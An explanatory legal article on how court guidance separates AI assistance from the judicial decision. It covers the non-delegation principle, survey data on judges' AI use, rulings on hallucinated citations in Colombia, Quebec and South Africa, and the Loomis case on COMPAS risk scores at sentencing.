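# Where court guidance draws the line between AI assistance and judicial decision

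## What judges do, and what court guidance on AI is

Court guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, policies, guidelines and ethics opinions in which courts and judicial bodies set out how judges and their staff may use AI at work. It spread from 2023, after chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use, and judges in many countries now work under some version of it. Almost all of it allows AI to assist with some of a judge's work but reserves the judicial function for the judge alone. That function includes finding the facts, interpreting and applying the law, deciding the outcome and giving reasons. The boundary between assistance and the judicial function is hard to define in the abstract and somewhat easier to see in a particular case.

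### One claim, from filing to judgment

Suppose a builder files a claim against a homeowner for £9,000, the unpaid price of a new roof. The homeowner files a defence in which she says the roof leaked and she paid another firm £2,500 to repair it. The two sides exchange documents and witness statements, then send the judge written submissions, which set out their arguments about the facts and the law. The judge reads these before the hearing, where the builder and the homeowner give evidence and answer questions from the other side. A surveyor might also give an expert opinion on the leak. All this evidence and argument makes up the record, which is the material that is properly before the court and that both parties have had a chance to contest.

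Then the judge has to find the facts. The builder blames a satellite installer who walked on the tiles; the homeowner blames bad work around the chimney. The judge weighs the accounts and decides which is more likely than not to be true, the usual standard in a civil case. If the judge believes the homeowner, the next step is to apply the law. A builder must work with reasonable care and skill, and a customer who pays to repair defective work may deduct the reasonable cost from the price. The judge applies that law to the facts and concludes that the chimney work fell short, that £2,500 was a fair price for the repair, and that the homeowner therefore owes £6,500. The judge orders her to pay it and writes out the reasons.

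In practice, the steps in deciding a case don't always happen in order. A judge reading the submissions is already forming a view of which facts matter, and may go back to the evidence after looking up the law. Procedure also varies by country. In much of continental Europe and Latin America, the judge leads the questioning and works more from a written file. But someone has to do each step before there is a judgment.

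A written judgment has conventional parts. The procedural history records who filed what, and when. The facts section combines the undisputed background with the judge's findings on what the parties dispute. The issues are the questions the court has to answer, such as whether the work was defective and whether the repair bill was reasonable. In the analysis, the judge states the law, applies it and explains why the losing argument failed. The order is the operative part, which might require one party to pay £6,500 by a set date.

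Some of these parts require much more deciding than others, and the headings don't reliably show which. Any two careful people with the court file would write nearly the same procedural history of the roof case. But a single sentence in the facts section, that the water came in at the chimney, nearly settles the case, even though that section may look equally neutral.

### What clerks and judicial assistants do

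Judges had help with this work long before AI. The word "clerk" covers two jobs. A court clerk runs the registry: filings, fees, hearing dates and data entry. A law clerk, in American usage, is a lawyer, often a recent graduate, who works for a particular judge. Law clerks read the filings, research the law, check citations, write memos on the issues and, in many chambers, write the first draft of the opinion. The judge edits or discards the draft and signs the final opinion. Judicial assistants in England do similar research and summarising, mostly for senior judges, but they do not usually draft the judgment. In both systems, an assistant may prepare material and make proposals, but the judge decides the case.

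Many trial judges have no such help, which is one reason AI appeals to them. A judge quoted in the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey of US state courts, had lost a clerk to funding problems. The judge now uses AI tools to transcribe hearings and to do work a law clerk would have done, comparing material with case law and statutes.

### Chatbots, court tools and risk scores

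Most court guidance since 2023 concerns generative AI, which produces new text or other content in response to a request. The systems that matter for judges are large language models. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, defines them as models that learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, by training on enormous quantities of text.

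This way of working can produce hallucinations, which are false outputs presented as fact. A model trained on thousands of legal citations can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that never existed. *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, a study by Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), describes an early example in which a federal judgment written with ChatGPT cited precedents that did not exist. In November 2023 the Brazilian press reported that the judge would face an investigation. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also counts misleading accounts of the law and factual errors as hallucinations. These are harder to catch, because looking up a citation exposes an invented case but not a wrong account of a real case's holding.

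A public chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is open to anyone, and English judges must treat whatever they type into one as "published to all the world". An approved court tool is a system that the court has vetted and supplies under its own terms. According to Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, English judges gained access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat through the judiciary's online platform in April 2025. For a pilot project, the Superior Court of Québec commissioned nine AI agents, each built for a narrow task such as translation, legislative research or legal citation.

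Courts approve particular AI tools mostly to protect confidentiality. Copilot runs on the same sort of language model as a public chatbot and can hallucinate in the same way, so a judge who switches to it solves the privacy problem but not the accuracy problem. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* strongly discourages outside tools for reasons beyond privacy, including the worry that they "could potentially usurp the judicial function". Commercial legal databases such as Westlaw now also have AI features, which draw on a publisher's library of real cases. This makes invented citations less likely, so the main danger is that the AI misreads a case's holding.

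Statistical risk scoring is older than chatbots and produces a number instead of text. In criminal courts, a program compares a defendant's history and questionnaire answers with data on past offenders to estimate how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The program estimates only that likelihood, but the result can bear directly on the sentence. A judge could ask a chatbot about any step of the roof case, from the date of filing to who should win.

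### Kinds of guidance, and what follows from a breach

The documents that limit these uses differ considerably in legal force. The strongest are binding rules made by bodies with power to regulate the courts, such as California's rule 10.430. As the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* summarises it, this rule requires any court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy covering its staff, and covering judges in tasks outside their adjudicative role. Judges' use of AI in deciding cases falls under a separate text, standard 10.80, which is a recommendation, like California's other standards. Judicial independence probably explains the difference, since a rule about how judges reach decisions is more sensitive than a rule about office software.

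Advisory guidelines are far more common. They are usually issued by a chief justice, a judicial council or a committee of judges, and they describe good practice without creating an offence. England and Wales, New Zealand and Hong Kong have guidelines for their judges. Such guidelines can have little authority behind them. The South Korean guidelines of February 2025, for example, came from the Court Artificial Intelligence Research Society.

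Ethics opinions come from the committees that interpret codes of judicial conduct. A committee answers a question, such as whether a judge may use a chatbot for research, by applying existing duties like competence and confidentiality. The opinion is usually advisory, but following it gives a judge a good defense against a later complaint.

Legislatures have so far set few detailed rules on how judges may use AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes systems meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, but this regulates products more than it instructs judges. Governments have a constitutional reason to leave such instructions to the judiciary. Asked in November 2025 how the government would ensure that judges use AI safely, the British minister Sarah Sackman replied, in the Ministry of Justice's *Courts* (2025), that the judiciary is constitutionally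 independent and has established its own policies.

Court staff who ignore a binding AI policy answer to their employer. Judges have no employer in that sense, and a complaints body normally handles their discipline under the code of conduct. Departing from an advisory guideline is not misconduct in itself, though a complaints body may well take it into account.

The losing party cares whether the decision stands. An appeal court considers whether the hearing was fair and the decision right in law, so it can overturn or uphold a decision whether or not the judge followed AI guidelines. Much the same is true of arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties appoint by agreement. In April 2026 a Quebec judge annulled an arbitral award that relied on non-existent authorities. According to The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, the judge annulled it because an arbitrator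 cannot delegate the power to decide.

Court guidance on AI spread quickly. The senior judiciary of England and Wales issued its first version in December 2023, calling generative AI a "potentially useful secondary tool", as reported in Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful “secondary tool”, judges told*. It replaced that guidance twice in 2025, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* followed in October 2026. UNESCO consulted on draft guidelines for courts in 2024 and launched the final text, with 15 principles, in December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. Quebec's courts, from the Court of Appeal down to the municipal courts, adopted joint guidelines in September 2026, as reported in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’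 reasoning* (2026). The Victorian Law Reform Commission lists documents for judges or court staff from courts in eleven US states and from other places including Brazil, Colombia, Spain, the Indian state of Kerala and the Vatican. But only about half the US state court professionals whom the Thomson Reuters Institute surveyed in 2026 said their court had an AI policy, guiding principles or a governance committee.

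### How many judges use AI, and for what

The most careful count of judges' AI use is in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of US federal judges. In December 2025, a questionnaire was sent to a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. More had used Westlaw's AI research features (38.4%) than any other tool, followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

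Legal research was the main use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Very few judges used AI close to the judgment itself, with 1.8% using it to draft documents filed in cases and 4.5% to "inform decisions". Another 1.8%, or two judges, ticked "make decisions". It is unclear what those two meant, but taken literally, their answer describes the one thing that almost every guidance document forbids.

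These numbers are less reliable than they look. When asked what they used AI for, rather than which products they used, 51% of the judges said they did not use AI in their work at all, but fifteen of those judges had just reported using particular AI tools, three of them weekly. Some may have forgotten, or thought their use too slight to mention. One judge asked whether text prediction counted. The response rate was 22%, so the sample may also overrepresent judges with strong feelings for or against AI.

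Judges know less about their staff's use of AI than about their own. They reported more use of AI for research by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves, and several said they did not know what their staff did. One law clerk, after finishing a memo, asked an AI system out of curiosity to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Only a fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, while a third permitted it and about a quarter had no official policy.

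State courts look different in a survey published in August 2026 by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that supports the state judiciaries. About half the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research, and drafting and editing were the most common uses among court professionals generally. The sample was only 116 people in all court roles, and Thomson Reuters sells legal AI products, so the percentages deserve some caution. The more useful finding may be that an overwhelming majority of respondents used AI in some capacity, mostly through public platforms such as ChatGPT, while only a little over 10% said their court had built AI tools into its operations. In a survey of 443 people a year earlier, covered in LawSites' *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025), 17% said their court was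 using generative AI. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show a trend, but much of the AI use that court guidance has to govern evidently wasn't arranged by any court.

Colombia shows the same pattern in larger numbers. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports a survey of 1,391 judges and judicial staff at the start of a 50-hour course on AI in 2024, and 824 at the end. About a third used AI for work at the start and nearly half at the end. Over 80% of users relied on free versions. Users looked up case law (59%), legislation (52%) and definitions (51%), tasks where an unchecked hallucination does most harm. The respondents had volunteered for an AI course, and two thirds of them were staff, not judges. Gutiérrez and Peralta also summarise a UNESCO survey from late 2023, which covered 563 people in 96 countries, including prosecutors and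 lawyers. It found that 44% had used AI at work, but half of those users had tried it once or used it about monthly.

No comparable count exists for England and Wales, where most of the evidence comes from what judges have chosen to describe. Sargeant records that in September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first there to confirm in a reported decision that he had used Copilot. He used it to summarise the parties' documents. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has listed several uses for AI: transcription, searching emails and files, spotting details that could together identify someone in an anonymised judgment, and finding internal inconsistencies in a draft judgment.

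The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project* (2026) provides rare data on judges' use of AI that comes from logs rather than recollection. The 22 judges, all volunteers, opened 893 sessions across nine tools. Of those sessions, 479 were with the writing assistant, more than with the other eight tools combined. American federal judges, by contrast, had reported using AI a lot for research and hardly at all for drafting. Some of them may now be moving towards drafting too. By March 2026, federal judges were exploring AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

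## Why a judge may not hand over the decision

The rule behind this guidance is much older than AI. A person to whom the law gives a power to decide may not hand the decision to someone or something else. This is the non-delegation principle, which lawyers often quote in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate". The argument that it stops judges from giving their work to AI has four premises:

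1. The law gives the power to decide a case to a particular judge or panel.
2. That judge may not pass the power on unless the law allows it.
3. Deciding includes finding the facts and working out the reasons, as well as announcing the result.
4. A judge who lets an AI system do these things has passed the power on.

A judge may not hand a decision to AI, however good it is at law, just as a judge may not send the roof case to a wiser colleague and sign whatever comes back. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, stated in its 2024 guidelines that no judge may delegate the power to decide to an assistant or a computer program, whatever its capabilities. Justice Martin Sheehan quoted the guidelines in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), the Cour supérieure du Québec ruling that annulled a Quebec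 arbitrator's award. Evidence that AI decided cases more accurately than judges might be a reason to change the law, but it wouldn't permit a judge to let AI decide cases now.

Few lawyers would deny that the power to decide belongs to the judge. Most of the difficulty is in the last premise, because judges have always had help, and a helper can end up making the decision without anyone intending it.

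### Where the rule comes from

Several constitutions and treaties guarantee a hearing before a court. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, in both civil disputes and criminal trials. Section 11(d) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees such a tribunal only to people charged with an offence, so it would not help the homeowner in the roof case. Section 34 of South Africa's constitution covers any dispute that a court can resolve by applying the law. In the United States, due process offers similar protection. Colombian law adds the right to a *juez natural*, or natural judge, meaning the judge the law designates for the case.

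None of these provisions expressly requires the judge to be human, so lawyers have to infer that requirement from other material. The South African law firm Webber Wentzel does this in *The right to a human judge*. It cites section 165 of the country's constitution, which gives judicial authority to the courts; section 174, which allows an "appropriately qualified woman or man" to become a judicial officer; and a schedule under which that person must swear an oath. The firm also cites a 2025 Constitutional Court ruling that proper consideration of a case is part of a fair hearing, but that ruling concerned a court that had overlooked material, not one that had taken its reasoning from elsewhere. The firm's reading is still persuasive, since a program can't take an oath, but no South African court has yet had to decide a case on it.

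In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court explained why it matters to the parties who decides their case. A statute let the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum charges of livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards after a full hearing. The agents alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading their evidence and argument, which had gone to other officials. The Court held that if this was true, the order could not stand. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes. Otherwise the parties spend their effort persuading someone who has no power to decide. But the Court allowed assistants to take, sift and analyse the evidence, as long as the Secretary then considered it himself.

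The Cour supérieure du Québec treats the same maxim as part of the right to be heard. It also relies on a 2001 judgment in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that a body must itself exercise the power a statute gives it, unless the law expressly or implicitly allows delegation. Legislatures do allow some delegation, such as letting a registrar assess legal costs or enter judgment against a defendant who never replied. A chief justice's approval of an AI tool for research doesn't authorize such delegation, because a chief justice can't give away a power that the constitution or a statute has placed in each judge. In arbitration, the parties can agree to a larger role for AI because the arbitrator's power comes from them.

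### Why deciding includes the reasons

A judge who lets a chatbot supply the reasons in the roof case can't easily claim to have decided it alone, because the outcome mostly follows from the steps before it. Suppose the judge asks the chatbot whether the satellite installer or the chimney work caused the leak, and adopts its answer. The judge still writes the order for £6,500, but by then there is little left to decide except whether the repair bill was fair.

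Sheehan argues that writing reasons tests a decision. He cites a remark by the Quebec Court of Appeal that anyone who decides cases knows how often a first impression turns out to be wrong when they try to write down the grounds for it. The Supreme Court of Canada had similarly said in *Baker* (1999) that having to write reasons makes the decision-maker frame the issues and analyse them more rigorously. On this view, a judge who receives finished reasons has not tested the decision in this way. Sheehan also relies on the secrecy of deliberation. Arbitrators may not discuss a case with outsiders once they have begun to consider their decision, so that the award reflects only their own opinion.

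Taken strictly, the point about writing would rule out much ordinary practice. Many American judges sign opinions that a law clerk drafted, and editing a draft doesn't involve the same struggle as writing one. Sheehan's own rule is looser. He accepts researchers, clerks, help with translation and citations, and the use of the lawyers' written arguments. Others may even help with the drafting, provided that the decision-maker remains responsible for it and nobody could conclude that someone else had taken over. The reasons are therefore part of the decision, but the judge need not write every sentence of them. That leaves open what a judge must do with a draft to make it the judge's own.

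### Clerks and chatbots

A South African court has answered that question for an arbitrator's assistant. Dario Milo, who was the assistant, describes the case in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026). In 1999 he was a trainee working for Peter Reynolds, the arbitrator in a complex commercial dispute. Milo wrote the first draft of the award, following Reynolds's views on the dispute and his directions on structure. Reynolds then restructured the draft and made substantive changes. The losing company learned of Milo's role from Reynolds's itemised bill and went to court, arguing that Reynolds had delegated the decision to Milo.

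In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal found no misconduct where an arbitrator had used an assistant. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which, according to Milo, could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. But the assistant could never take over the decision, and the court's final question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

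Milo is hardly a neutral commentator on his own draft, but the question he quotes is a good one because it focuses on what the decision-maker did. If the question is whether the judge exercised judgment, it doesn't matter whether a person or software supplied the answer. This meets the objection a judge might raise that using software is no more delegation than using a calculator, since in ordinary usage people delegate to other people, and software can't hold an office or accept a power. A judge who copies out a chatbot's conclusion has still failed to judge, even if "abdication" is a better word for it than "delegation".

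An AI tool can do much of what Milo did. If the judge has worked through the roof case and dictates the findings, a language model can turn them into an orderly draft, and the judge can change or reject any of it. Neither the trainee nor the model has any right to decide. A judge who asks who should win and signs the memo that comes back has handed over the decision, whether the memo came from a clerk or from ChatGPT.

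Chatbots are less comparable to human assistants in what they know about a case. Milo served at the arbitration. A clerk can read the whole file, watch the surveyor give evidence and warn the judge that the surveyor changed his answer about the chimney. A chatbot has only its training and the material someone gives it, so a judge who relies on it may be using an assistant that has no record of most of the hearing.

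A clerk can also check whether a case exists. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) recounts that in January 2025 a South African judge who could not find the cases in a lawyer's application typed one of the citations into ChatGPT as an experiment. ChatGPT falsely stated that the case existed and was relevant. A trainee with the same question would have looked in the law reports, which AI tools built into legal databases can also search. Webber Wentzel point out that fabricated authorities look like real law, so a judge who reads an AI draft with the level of care that is enough for a clerk's draft can miss them.

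Courts also choose their clerks and bind them to confidentiality, and in the Reynolds case the parties had agreed to the assistant. A judge who uses a public chatbot is relying on help that nobody approved, and entering details of the case may breach the secrecy of deliberation, as Sheehan notes. Even with an approved court tool, the judge has to check the output more than a good clerk's work, and some requests that a clerk who knows the file could safely handle are unsafe to give a chatbot without that knowledge.

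### The Colombian judge who published his questions

Three recent rulings show how courts apply these ideas when a decision-maker has used AI, or seems to have. The judge in the Colombian case certainly used it. A mother had asked the courts to exempt her son, who has autism, from fees for his therapy and to make his health insurer pay for transport. She won, the insurer appealed, and on 30 January 2023 a circuit judge upheld the ruling. His judgment included four questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5 and its full answers, which supported the mother. He asked whether an autistic child was exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant claims of this kind, whether the fee was a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases.

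The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*. It took sworn evidence from the judge, who insisted that he had made the decision before he consulted ChatGPT. In March 2024 the court also put questions to ChatGPT and found that the answers varied with whether the user was identified as a judge or a student. One of the answers the judge had originally received wrongly placed the exemption in Law 1753 of 2015, the national development plan for 2014 to 2018. The judge had written that he checked the information from ChatGPT, so either he did not check this answer or he checked it badly.

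Even so, the Corte Constitucional found that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge and that his decision was valid. It inferred this partly from his testimony and partly from the order of his judgment, which set out his position, the constitutional provisions, a precedent and his conclusion on the facts before the ChatGPT answers. The order is weak evidence, because a judge can consult a chatbot before writing a word and still put its answers at the end. The content of the judgment is more convincing. The judge relied on a real Constitutional Court decision from 2016 about another mother whose autistic son needed transport and relief from the same fees, and he found that the insurer had not disproved this mother's lack of money. His reasons are complete without the ChatGPT answers. He was also upholding a result that another judge had reached.

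The court did criticise how he used the tool. It said that printing the exchange was not transparent enough, and that he should also have told the parties and explained what the tool could and could not do and why he needed it. The court also objected to his questions. In its view, judges may use a general-purpose chatbot only for descriptive information, such as what autism spectrum disorder is, and then only with care. They may not ask it how to resolve a case, and his question about whether courts should grant such claims came very close to that. Evidently, a judge can still make the decision himself after asking a chatbot an improper question.

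### The Quebec award with no real authorities

In the Quebec case, nobody had admitted to using AI. A company that runs a care home claimed about $1.2 million from a public health body for empty places it had kept available. The contract gave the company 90 days to file a notice of disagreement, but it took nearly three years. In August 2025 the arbitrator, whom the parties had chosen, dismissed the claim as too late. The company and its trade association then asked the Cour supérieure du Québec to annul the award, partly because the legal sources the award cited did not exist.

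Sheehan could not consider whether the arbitrator had got the law right, because a Quebec court may annul an award only on a short list of grounds that does not include errors of law. He thought the result was defensible, since the Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract term requiring notice within 120 days. He annulled the award for a serious departure from the agreed procedure. Sheehan reasoned that the parties had picked this arbitrator and could expect him to make the decision and write the reasons himself.

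The arbitrator had supported his own reasoning with five sources: an academic article, three court decisions and an arbitral award. The claimants proved that they were false. Nobody could find the article, the reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the award did not exist. Other case law appeared only in the document's summaries of the parties' arguments. The health body argued that finding AI use required expert evidence, but Sheehan disagreed and applied the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities. He inferred from the false sources that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

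Some of these inferences are much safer than others. The five sources do not exist, so the arbitrator almost certainly did not check them. A generative system very likely produced them, because people who misremember cases rarely invent a full set with plausible reference numbers. But the false sources don't show who decided that the notice was late. The arbitrator may have reached that view at the half-day hearing and then asked a chatbot for some law to support it. The judgment records no account from him of how he wrote the award.

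Sheehan's conclusion is easier to defend if the reasons are part of the decision. Every source the arbitrator relied on in his reasoning was false, so nothing showed that he had done the legal analysis himself. Sheehan also thought the breach had probably affected the result, because a proper check might have made the arbitrator reconsider. But he limited the ruling so that an award would not necessarily be set aside because it had a few wrong references or because its author used AI as a drafting aid. On an ordinary appeal, a correct decision might stand despite a breach like this one.

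Sheehan also had to deal with two cases in which Canada's Federal Court had upheld immigration decisions made with the help of a program called Chinook. In both cases, the evidence showed that an officer had decided each application. According to the immigration department, Chinook only displayed information from the file and contained no AI. Those cases were easy because there was direct evidence of who had decided, which Sheehan did not have.

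### The South African judgment with a fictitious case

An appeal court usually has more freedom than Sheehan did, because it can decide the case again. The High Court of South Africa did so in *FJL v TGO* (2026). A divorced father had tried to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one, and an acting judge, a practising lawyer sitting temporarily, ruled that they should stay. In March 2026 the acting judge ordered that this ruling take effect while the father pursued a further appeal. The father challenged that order before three judges, and shortly before the hearing his lawyers filed a list of errors in the acting judge's reasons.

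The lawyers counted 11 discrepancies, though the table in the judgment has 12 entries. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a law librarian and a court researcher confirmed it. Judges made some of these kinds of mistakes long before chatbots, such as a citation that was wrong in the text but right in the footnote, and a quotation that came from an older case the cited judgment had itself been quoting. More strangely, two real cases appeared with passages from other judgments, and a case cited in five paragraphs, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, did not exist. The acting judge had credited some of the references to the mother's junior advocate, but both sides agreed that she had not supplied them.

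Two of the three judges upheld the order and declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought a hallucination was the most plausible explanation, certainly for *Lubbe*, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. He had not had a chance to explain himself, and she considered it improper to ask him in private. She sent the matter to the lawyers' regulator for investigation. She wrote that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that he had breached his oath and the father's rights under section 34. This part of her opinion is not binding, because the outcome did not depend on it.

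Her caution was justified. The errors prove that the acting judge cited cases he had not properly read. They are also fair evidence that AI was used somewhere, though perhaps only for research, and perhaps by someone else. They show very little about who weighed the children's interests. The main finding against the father, that he had created the crisis himself by stopping the school fees, came from the evidence in the case, and Opperman agreed with it.

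Because the authorities were false, she considered the question afresh using real ones and reached the same result as the acting judge. Opperman also quoted a stricter approach from the Supreme Court of India, which held in July 2026 that a decision which relies on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the outcome. This rule avoids the problem of proving delegation, because it requires proof only that the authority is false. But it also invalidates correct decisions. Under it, the mother might have lost an order that all three appeal judges thought right, and the children could have had to change schools in the middle of the year.

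### Why delegation is so hard to prove

False citations are mainly evidence of poor checking. A judge who lets a chatbot decide a case and then checks every reference will leave no sign of it in the judgment, while one who decides alone but adds an invented case at the last minute will appear to have delegated the decision. As AI systems hallucinate less, false citations will become rarer, and their absence will be weaker evidence that the judge made the decision. How closely the reasons engage with the record is a better sign. If they ignore what a witness said under questioning, or an argument that the losing party pressed, this suggests that nobody considered it. However, a capable system with the full file could also produce reasons that address the testimony and arguments.

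Better evidence would have to come from the judge's drafts and notes, which litigants can hardly ever see. The livestock agents in *Morgan* were able to question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision, but when the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court compared him to a judge and held that he should never have had to answer. According to Webber Wentzel, South African law similarly keeps deliberation secret and presumes that judges keep their oath unless there is cogent evidence otherwise. The firm concludes that a right to a human judge is difficult, perhaps impossible, to enforce.

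Disclosure by the judge would help. The English guidance does not generally require judges to describe their preparatory work, and New Zealand's expressly exempts them from disclosing their use of a chatbot. South Africa may require disclosure. Press reports cited by Webber Wentzel describe a draft policy that would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI to a court document, but according to Mawson the judiciary had not finalised it by October 2026.

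One South African judge has already done something like this. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, an August 2026 case about the repossession of a Mercedes, the driver claimed that the bank had not credited some of his payments. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile the driver's records with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment and stated that the result was accurate. Because of that disclosure, the driver knows which finding came from ChatGPT, and an appeal court can redo the sums. It would be much harder for the court to check a finding that one witness was more believable than another.

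## State v. Loomis: a score may inform a sentence but not determine it

American courts faced a version of this problem years before ChatGPT, when the reports judges read before sentencing began to include computer-generated risk scores. In the leading case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider such a score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court relied on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, rather than on the non-delegation principle. But it reached much the same compromise as later guidance on AI, which lets a program contribute to a decision that the judge still has to make.

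### The shooting, the score and the sentence

In February 2013, someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis was driving and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety. Loomis said he had driven the car only later that evening. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

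The corrections department then prepared a presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender. The department attached scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program the company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS draws on an offender's criminal file and an interview, and shows, as three bars on a scale of one to ten, the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also listed 21 questions and answers about his past, which recorded 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

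These scores describe groups of people. The corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a poor record on supervision would score medium or high for violence even with no violent offences. In Rosenberg (2015), *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer recounts a comparison made by David Thompson, a psychologist who testified for Loomis: even if 95% of defendants who go to trial are guilty, a court can't use that figure to convict the next defendant without a trial.

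The presentence report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge, Scott Horne, that Loomis's high scores were factors in choosing the right sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

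Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Horne refused, explaining that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without them.

### What the court decided

The first of Loomis's three objections was about secrecy. A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe treats the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. Even the list of factors was unclear. Thompson testified that the risk scores used only criminal history, current age and age at first offence, while Northpointe's guide also mentioned criminal associates and drug use. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge, could check the 21 answers and could argue that other evidence showed the scores to be wrong. This only partly answers the objection, because a defendant who can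 correct the number of arrests still can't show that the program gives arrests too much weight.

He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualised sentence. The court accepted that this would be a problem if the score were the determinative factor. But it thought a score considered with other evidence would give the judge a fuller picture of the offender. Judges could disagree with a score, as the corrections department expected its own staff to do in about 10% of cases.

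Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took gender into account. The parties disagreed about whether it treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. The court reasoned that men reoffend more often on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both sexes. It also found no proof that Horne had relied on gender. Loomis had not argued that COMPAS violated his right to equal protection, so the court did not decide that question.

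No justice dissented from the decision to uphold the sentence. Under the ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score as one relevant factor in:

- diverting a low-risk offender from prison to an alternative;
- assessing whether an offender can live safely and effectively under supervision in the community;
- setting the conditions of probation and supervision, and responding to violations.

A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. When deciding whether community supervision would be safe and effective, the judge may not treat the score as the determinative factor. The judge must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. The court set these limits because COMPAS estimates the risk of reoffending, while a sentence also has to punish and deter.

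Any presentence report that includes COMPAS scores must now set out these limits in writing, along with five cautions. First, Northpointe keeps its scoring method secret. Second, the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Third, some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Fourth, COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. Fifth, Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

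Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS along with other factors but may not rely on it, in the sense of depending on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. She also thought the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

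Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The court invited the federal government's view, and the U.S. Solicitor General's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* recommended that it refuse. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), the government accepted that risk scores raised "novel constitutional questions" that might deserve attention in a future case. But it thought this case was a poor one for answering them, partly because Wisconsin had approved only narrow uses and Horne would have passed the same sentence anyway. The court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which does not mean that the justices agreed with Wisconsin.

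### The undecided judge

A score informs a sentence when the judge considers it with the other evidence and decides how much weight to give it. If the outcome follows from the score without that judgment, the score determines the sentence. Sending everyone who scored above seven to prison would be a clear example, but most real cases are harder to classify.

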